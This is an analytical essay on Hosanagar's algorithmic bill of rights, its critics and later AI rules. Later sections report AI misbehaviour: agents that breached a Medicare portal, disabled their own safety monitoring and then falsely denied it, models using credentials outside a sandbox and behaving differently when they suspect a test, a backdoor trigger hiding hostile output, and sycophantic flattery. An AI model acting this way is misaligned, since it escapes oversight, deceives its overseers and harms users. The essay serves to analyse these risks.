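Hosanagar and Jair conclude that companies should tell people the main factors behind a decision but need not publish their source code. Two of their reasons are stronger than the grading experiment. A machine learning program may have only a few hundred lines of code, which reveal little about what it learned from its data. Publishing everything also helps people cheat. Students who know that an essay-grading program looks for the phrase "according to published research" can put it in every paragraph.

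Eli Talbert, a data scientist for the US military, develops the point about cheating in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (June 2026). When people know how a system scores them, they can raise their score without improving at what the system is supposed to measure. An industry has grown up to do this for borrowers' credit scores, and another for websites' search rankings. Talbert would limit public disclosure when people have a strong incentive to game a system, the skill to work out how, and a gap to exploit between what the system measures and its intended outcome. Regulators, auditors and approved researchers would see the details instead, much as researchers can study confidential census data in secure facilities.

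Talbert would still tell people that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and would give them a way to challenge the decision. Hosanagar and Jair want people to see much the same things, but they disagree with Talbert about auditors. They warn that relying on auditors "merely shifts the burden of belief" from the algorithm to the regulator, and Talbert accepts that an audit is only as good as the agency's ability to interpret it. But an auditor can compare thousands of decisions and find a pattern that no rejected applicant could see in a single explanation. This makes audits better at finding discrimination, but an applicant still needs an explanation to correct a mistake in her own file.

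Openness also does not always lead to harmful gaming. If a lender announces that paying bills on time raises a borrower's score, some borrowers will start paying on time. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2022), a mathematical analysis, identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains from making its algorithm transparent, even though users respond strategically.

### The four pillars

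The bill of rights in Hosanagar's book has four pillars:

1. People affected by an algorithm's decisions have a right to a description of the data used to train it, and to details of how that data was collected.
2. They have a right to an explanation of the procedures the algorithm uses.
3. They have a right to some control over how the algorithm works, through a feedback loop between user and algorithm.
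4. Users have a responsibility to be aware of the unanticipated consequences of automated decisions.

The third pillar covers several kinds of control. Hosanagar's examples include telling a smart speaker to stop listening, flagging a Facebook post as false and overruling a driverless car. In The Verge's *A technology expert gives four suggestions on how to rein in algorithms*, he adds protesting against a lender's use of postcodes, which can stand in for race. The speaker's owner and the car's passenger can control the device directly, but the Facebook user and the borrower can only object and hope the company listens.

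The book also discusses seven principles that the ACM, an association of computing professionals, published in 2017. They are awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. getAbstract's review misattributes the first five to Hosanagar. His own four pillars have a weakness, because they omit the redress and audits that the ACM asks for.

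Hosanagar added audits when he promoted the book. He told Knowledge at Wharton that companies should audit algorithms before using them in areas such as recruiting, and that the auditors should be independent of the team that built the system. His later Indiaspora essay, *The Ethics of AI and Automated Decisions*, makes audits a pillar and merges the two rights to information, so the total stays at four. The auditors would test how the algorithm might fail and check for bias, threats to privacy and vulnerability to attack. Independence from the developers is a modest requirement, since another department of the same company would meet it.

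### Predictim and the babysitters

While looking for a babysitter, Hosanagar came across Predictim, a start-up that rated applicants based on their social media posts. As he explains in *AI Assistants or Digital Despots?*, a parent entered an applicant's name, city and email address, and the service scored the applicant from 1 to 5 for bullying, disrespect, explicit content and signs of drug abuse. Hosanagar briefly tried it on family and friends. After criticism in the press in late 2018, Facebook and Twitter blocked Predictim's access to their data, the company paused its full launch, and the website later shut down.

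Most critics of Predictim objected to the invasion of privacy. Hosanagar considered this a legitimate concern but not the main one, because employers already read applicants' posts. In a survey he cites, seven in ten companies did so, and 57 percent of those had found something that made them reject a candidate. His main objection was that nobody could tell how Predictim worked or how well. He inferred from "several telltale signs" that a neural network was classifying each post, and he doubted that it could distinguish someone describing a cocaine binge from someone discussing *Narcos*, a television series about drug traffickers.

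Suppose Predictim had given a babysitter a bad drug score because of her posts about *Narcos*. Under the first pillar, she would learn that the system had used her posts and what examples it was trained on to detect drug use. The second would entitle her to an explanation, which might identify the posts that lowered her score, and the third would let her report the error. Under the fourth, the parent should know that the program can make such mistakes.

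The case also shows two gaps in the bill. Predictim's users are parents, so a feedback button for users might never be available to the babysitters it scores. Even if a babysitter got her score corrected, the parent might already have hired someone else, and the four pillars would not entitle the babysitter to redress.

The other gap concerns whether the score was useful. Hosanagar notes that Predictim offered no evidence that people who swear online are less reliable babysitters. A program could identify every swear word correctly, explain each score and accept corrections, and still be useless for choosing a babysitter. To find this out, an auditor would need to compare the scores with how babysitters actually behaved.

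Hosanagar and his wife eventually turned down every applicant on what he calls "just a hunch." The applicants could not have inspected or contested that hunch either, so it is fair to ask why a start-up should owe them more than a parent does. The best answer is probably scale, as with résumé screeners, because a widely used score could affect an applicant's chances with every family in the city.

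### Objections to the bill

Publishers Weekly called the bill of rights in Hosanagar's book a well-intentioned idea that "comes across as impractical", because describing training data and procedures to the average person would be daunting. Hosanagar gives a reasonable reply in a VentureBeat interview, *How to control algorithms that want to run your life*, where he asks lenders only for the three or four factors that mattered most in refusing credit. A lender using a dozen variables could do that, but it would be much harder for a company whose neural network processes thousands of posts, and a simple list of factors might misrepresent what the network did. Hosanagar concedes that some of the best-performing models are the most opaque. The objection is therefore strongest for the systems that worry him most, unless regulators are willing to keep such systems out of decisions that companies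 have to explain.

getAbstract likewise complains that the book does not say how anyone would produce the explanations, and finds its chapters on regulation naive about the power and secrecy of large technology companies. The charge of naivety is only partly fair. Hosanagar told VentureBeat that Facebook, Google and Amazon are all monopolies in their own fields and that individual action alone will not solve the problem. He opposed Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to break them up, because he thought it would be costly and that tighter regulation had worked well enough with Microsoft. His book proposes an independent Algorithmic Safety Board, which he compared to the Federal Reserve. But the Federal Reserve can give banks orders, and when he described the board to The Verge, it would offer best practices, "some sort of oversight" and a place to take complaints. A board with only those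 powers could not make a company explain anything.

He also urges consumers to use their knowledge, votes and money, and if necessary to stop using a product. In the same VentureBeat interview, he admits that people who delete such apps eventually come back because everyone else is still on them. A babysitter or a defendant can't opt out, because someone else chose the software.

The National finds the bill sensible but doubts that people who make "piles of money" from algorithms will agree to restrain them. Hosanagar could cite as counterexamples Facebook, which let users report false news after two years of criticism, and Predictim's collapse. But both cases needed a public scandal, and most screening software never attracts one. In his essay on Predictim, Hosanagar comes close to conceding the point when he doubts that industry will explain its decisions "without pressure from above".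 The bill makes more sense as a list of demands for legislators than as a code for companies to adopt.

### The bill's influence and later rules

The book did influence one prominent list of demands. In the Vox article *10 things we should all demand from Big Tech right now*, Samuel (2019) introduces the idea of an algorithmic bill of rights through Hosanagar's book, then asks ten experts, including him, to name a protection that the law should guarantee. The resulting list includes versions of his rights to transparency, explanation and feedback. It adds consent, freedom from bias, data portability, redress, independent oversight, and national and global regulation. It also turns his fourth pillar, people's duty to be aware, into a right to free education about algorithms.

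In the widely read annual slide deck *Internet Trends 2019*, Meeker (2019) reproduced the list and called Hosanagar the "original proposer" of an algorithmic bill of rights. That is too generous, since others had already called for such protections, as Samuel notes. Earlier proposals also make it hard to trace later laws to the book. The ACM's principles came out two years before it, and Hosanagar cites the European Union's data protection law as a model for the right to an explanation.

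In 2022 the White House published its own AI bill of rights, which asked for notice and explanation, protection from discrimination, and access to a human alternative. Access to a human went further than Hosanagar's third pillar, because an official might reverse a decision, but the document had no legal force. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding and comes closest to his second pillar. People seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Talbert describes the Act as opening systems to regulators, but it also gives individuals this right.

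Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Requiring an outside auditor is stricter than Hosanagar's proposal. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, but need not check whether it picks good employees.

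The White House has also said that six large AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These commitments are voluntary and don't give rejected applicants a right to an explanation.

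## Reviews, press coverage and the book's framework after generative AI

Most reviewers read the book in early 2019, before any of these rules existed, and judged it mainly as an introduction for newcomers. Kirkus Reviews thought little in it would surprise "anyone who keeps up with tech news" and found it less compelling than recent books by the technology critics Jaron Lanier and Edward Tenner. Publishers Weekly also complained of "overly familiar terrain" in the early chapters, but valued Hosanagar's account of how Amazon's and Netflix's recommendation systems narrow people's choices. That account draws on his own research, so it was the part readers were least likely to have seen elsewhere.

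Reviewers disagreed about how well Hosanagar explains the technology. Publishers Weekly said he had "mixed success" because he never fully overcame the subject's complexity. In Library Journal, Nancy Marksbury was disappointed by his comparison of machine learning with deep learning, its many-layered modern form, but found the predictability-resilience paradox convincing. Booklist called the book an "outstanding introduction", and The National praised its clear history of machine intelligence. Apart from The National's, these are one-paragraph notices, written largely for booksellers and librarians. None of them checked Hosanagar's figures or his account of the Facebook experiment.

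In *Algorithms Rule*, a review for getAbstract, Meyer (2023) called Hosanagar a superb writer and the book a worthy college text for beginners, though he also called it "basic". The review contains some slips, such as the claim that AlphaGo worked out the rules of Go by playing, when its programmers had supplied them.

Much of the other coverage came from Hosanagar or people promoting the book. The publisher printed endorsements from Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. Newspapers and websites ran extracts. The host of a New Books Network podcast said everyone should read the book, and Gradient Flow also interviewed Hosanagar on a podcast, where he discussed the paradox and the bill of rights. Wharton's executive education site and the student newspaper at his university covered the book too. Academic journals seem to have given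 it much less attention, although The Book Review India covered it and Donoghue's article on platform workers borrowed the paradox.

### Self-driving cars

Meyer's most specific criticism concerns driverless cars. According to Meyer, Hosanagar claims that they have far fewer accidents than human drivers and scolds people who trust humans more. Meyer found this "somewhat credulous" because such cars would not be a viable option for some years. In a spring 2019 interview with The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Algorithms are everywhere*, Hosanagar said it was "almost unethical" to let people cause accidents by texting and drinking when driverless cars would soon be safer than any human driver.

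The evidence in 2019 could not support a claim that driverless cars already caused fewer deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated the mileage needed to show this in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering *n* million miles without a death would be *e*<sup>−0.0109*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent at about 275 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive that far without killing anyone to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer. Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven about 10 million miles by late 2018, mostly with a person ready to take over. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

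Later evidence is much more favorable to Hosanagar. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at junctions. Waymo employees did the study, and it covers one company in a few cities, so it does not show that driverless cars in general are safer. It also covers too few miles to establish whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes.

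A good average safety record can hide unusual faults. During the 2025–26 school year, Austin's school district reported about twenty cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. Meyer was therefore right that Hosanagar had got ahead of the evidence, but his own scepticism has held up poorly. When he wrote, Waymo had already been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix for two years.

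### Code and data in a language model

The book came out more than three years before ChatGPT, and its division between nature and nurture is harder to apply to large language models than to recommendation systems. In a blog post about the book's page 99, Hosanagar (2019) contrasted diagnostic programs that follow doctors' rules, such as suspecting bacteria rather than a virus when a fever lasts over a week, with programs that learn from medical data. Language models begin as an extreme case of learning from data.

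A model's nature would be its architecture, or the layout of its neural network, and its training objective, the formula that scores its predictions. During the main stage of training, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network to reduce the average penalty. The model's nurture would be the text it trains on, which includes web pages, books and computer code. The formula rewards only good prediction, so the model learns to continue insults just as it learns to continue recipes.

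Companies then shape the model through post-training, which resembles a deliberate upbringing. They show it examples of good answers and ask people to choose between pairs of replies. A second model learns from these choices to score replies. If two replies score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the reply scoring *a* is 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)), so about 88 in 100 raters would be expected to choose a reply with a two-point lead. The companies then train the original model to produce replies that score well.

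Hosanagar's two categories, code and data, fit this stage badly. The ratings are data, but the company commissions them and tells the raters what to look for. The objective looks like code, but it contains a scoring model learned from people's choices.

OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to ChatGPT within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter users and endorse poor decisions. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users supplied the ratings and engineers decided how much they counted, so neither the data nor the code alone explains the result. The case is also awkward for the book's third pillar, which recommends a feedback loop between user and algorithm, because such a loop helped to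 cause the fault.

The prompt, the text a model receives before it replies, is part of the user interaction that Hosanagar and Miller added to the framework in 2020. But companies also write standing instructions that users don't normally see. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler in public posts, much as Tay had nine years earlier. Its developer, xAI, blamed instructions not to fear offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Engineers wrote those instructions, which makes them "nature" in the book's framework, but they were in ordinary English and the model processed them in the same way as a user's message.

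### How narrow training data can change behaviour broadly

The most striking support for Hosanagar's emphasis on nurture comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. None of the examples expressed a view about people, politics or AI.

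The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said AI should enslave humans. The rate was lower on a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance.

Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user said it was for a computer security class. In those examples, the assistant was doing what the user wanted. A plausible explanation is that the model learned from the insecure code examples without this context to behave like someone who deceives people, and carried this over to unrelated subjects.

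In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The model then gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

These results support the book's claim that data can produce behaviour no programmer intended, but they weaken the case for one of its remedies. The first pillar gives people a right to a description of the training data. An accurate description here would mention 6,000 programming exercises with faulty answers. A reader might expect bad code from that, but few would expect praise for enslaving humanity. Testing the finished model would reveal more, though it can miss behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the hidden phrase.

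### Agents and the paradox

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending email, with little supervision between steps. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of the agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

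These incidents fit Hosanagar's paradox well, since more adaptable systems did things that their makers did not expect and could not fully explain. But a list of incidents does not show how often agents fail. Companies are using agents for far more tasks, so the number of failures could rise even if each agent became more dependable.

Anthropic has published results from testing its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The more capable model was therefore also more predictable, at least in this test, because it stayed inside the sandbox in nearly every scenario.

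The newer model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3.1 percent figure understates how often it would break the rules in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

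Research by two of Hosanagar's Wharton colleagues, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, points to a better version of the paradox. Wharton Human-AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that modern AI tools fail "rarely, but unpredictably", and that greater reliability makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check them. Suppose a company pays a reviewer only for the errors she finds, and each check takes effort she values at 50p. A reward of £5 per error covers her effort if one output in ten is wrong, but the reward must rise to £50 if only one in a hundred is. There may be fewer failures overall, while each remaining one becomes more likely to get past a human.

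Hosanagar writes little about systems that act on their own in this way. XiaoIce and Tay wrote text, but most of the book's other examples are programs that rank options, score people or perform one task, such as driving. The rights he proposes are for people affected by an algorithm's decisions. When an agent breaks into a portal, the people who run or rely on it need security and compensation more than an explanation or a feedback button.

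It also gives little attention to catastrophic risk. In 2019 Hosanagar told The Daily Pennsylvanian that engineers and social critics ignored each other, which led to extreme fear on one side and sometimes unchecked development on the other. He took misuse by governments seriously enough to propose international standards for AI and collective action against "rogue states". But he said that anyone tempted to reject a technology should ask what the alternative is and whether the technology can be fixed. He almost always found that the alternative was very poor and that the problems could be fixed. Those questions suit a biased recommender, which a company can correct after complaints, but they are less useful when the first serious failure might be irreversible.

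### Hosanagar's work since 2023

Hosanagar's later research keeps the book's interest in control and variety but applies it to people who work with AI. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, ran an experiment with 285 students. Each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. Two fellow students and two outside raters scored each story from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of using the chatbot:

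- **Human Confirmation:** ChatGPT produced the idea, outline, draft and edits, and the student could only accept or reject them.
- **Human Creativity:** the student devised the idea and outline alone, then ChatGPT drafted and edited the story.
- **Copilot:** the student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

All three took about the same time. Between the two days, the change in story quality was 0.43 points worse under Human Confirmation than under Copilot. The gap with Human Creativity was 0.27 points, which could be chance. The assigned method also affected how varied the stories were:

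| How students wrote | Genres per story | Genre similarity within group | Story similarity within group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3.45 | 0.532 | 0.647 |
| Human Creativity | 3.55 | 0.533 | 0.710 |
| Copilot | 3.76 | 0.527 | 0.743 |
| Human Confirmation | 4.07 | 0.592 | 0.779 |

The similarity scores compare each story with the average of the others in its group, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. When ChatGPT did the most work, each story combined more genres, but the stories as a group were more alike. Hosanagar had found something similar with recommendation systems, which can introduce each person to new products while concentrating the market on the same products. The comparison with unaided writing is weaker than the others because every student wrote without AI first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the second story.

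The study also complicates the book's view of control. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people accepted a model far more readily when they could adjust its predictions by just two points. Students in the Human Confirmation group could reject anything ChatGPT wrote, yet they were less satisfied with the process than the other groups. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story". The group's average rating for flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31, although this change was not clearly different from those in the other groups. People may accept a forecast if they have a little control over it, but they seem to want a larger part in something they are supposed to have created.

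Hosanagar and Ahn expect the quality results to change as AI improves, and think the desire for creative ownership will last longer. ChatGPT 3.5 is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the quality gap may already be out of date. The Human Confirmation rules also barred students from offering ideas at any stage, a restriction few writers using a chatbot at home would follow.

Hosanagar's public tone has changed more than his research interests. In 2019 he told The Daily Pennsylvanian that people could "vote with their wallets" and that companies respond when users threaten to uninstall an app. In late 2023 he told Knowledge at Wharton that AI was like a bullet train, and that the only option was to board it and help shape where it goes. He predicted a productivity boost unprecedented in human history, which would let people hand "the grunt work" to AI and do the most creative things themselves.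 He had a business interest in AI, since his start-up Jumpcut used language models to summarise film scripts.

Hosanagar is still concerned with distrust of algorithms. In an article for the business school IMD, he wrote that wariness of AI was most obvious in creative work (Hosanagar, 2024). He has also questioned some of the optimism about generative AI. In March 2025, he asked in his newsletter, *Creative Intelligence*, whether people expect too much of language models. That July he challenged the popular reassurance that AI won't replace workers, but someone using AI will.

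Hosanagar's current research covers shopping through AI, the design of human-AI collaboration and the use of AI to transform businesses, according to CommerceNext's *Kartik Hosanagar*. In 2026 he hosted a discussion about training people to direct AI's work, evaluate it and take responsibility for it, summarised in Wharton Human-AI Research's *As AI Takes On More Work, Which Skills Matter Most?*. These responsibilities go beyond the book's fourth pillar, which required only that users be aware of unintended consequences. However, the training is mainly for employers and their staff, and would help less with the defendants and rejected applicants whose cases made the book's argument for rights most pressing.
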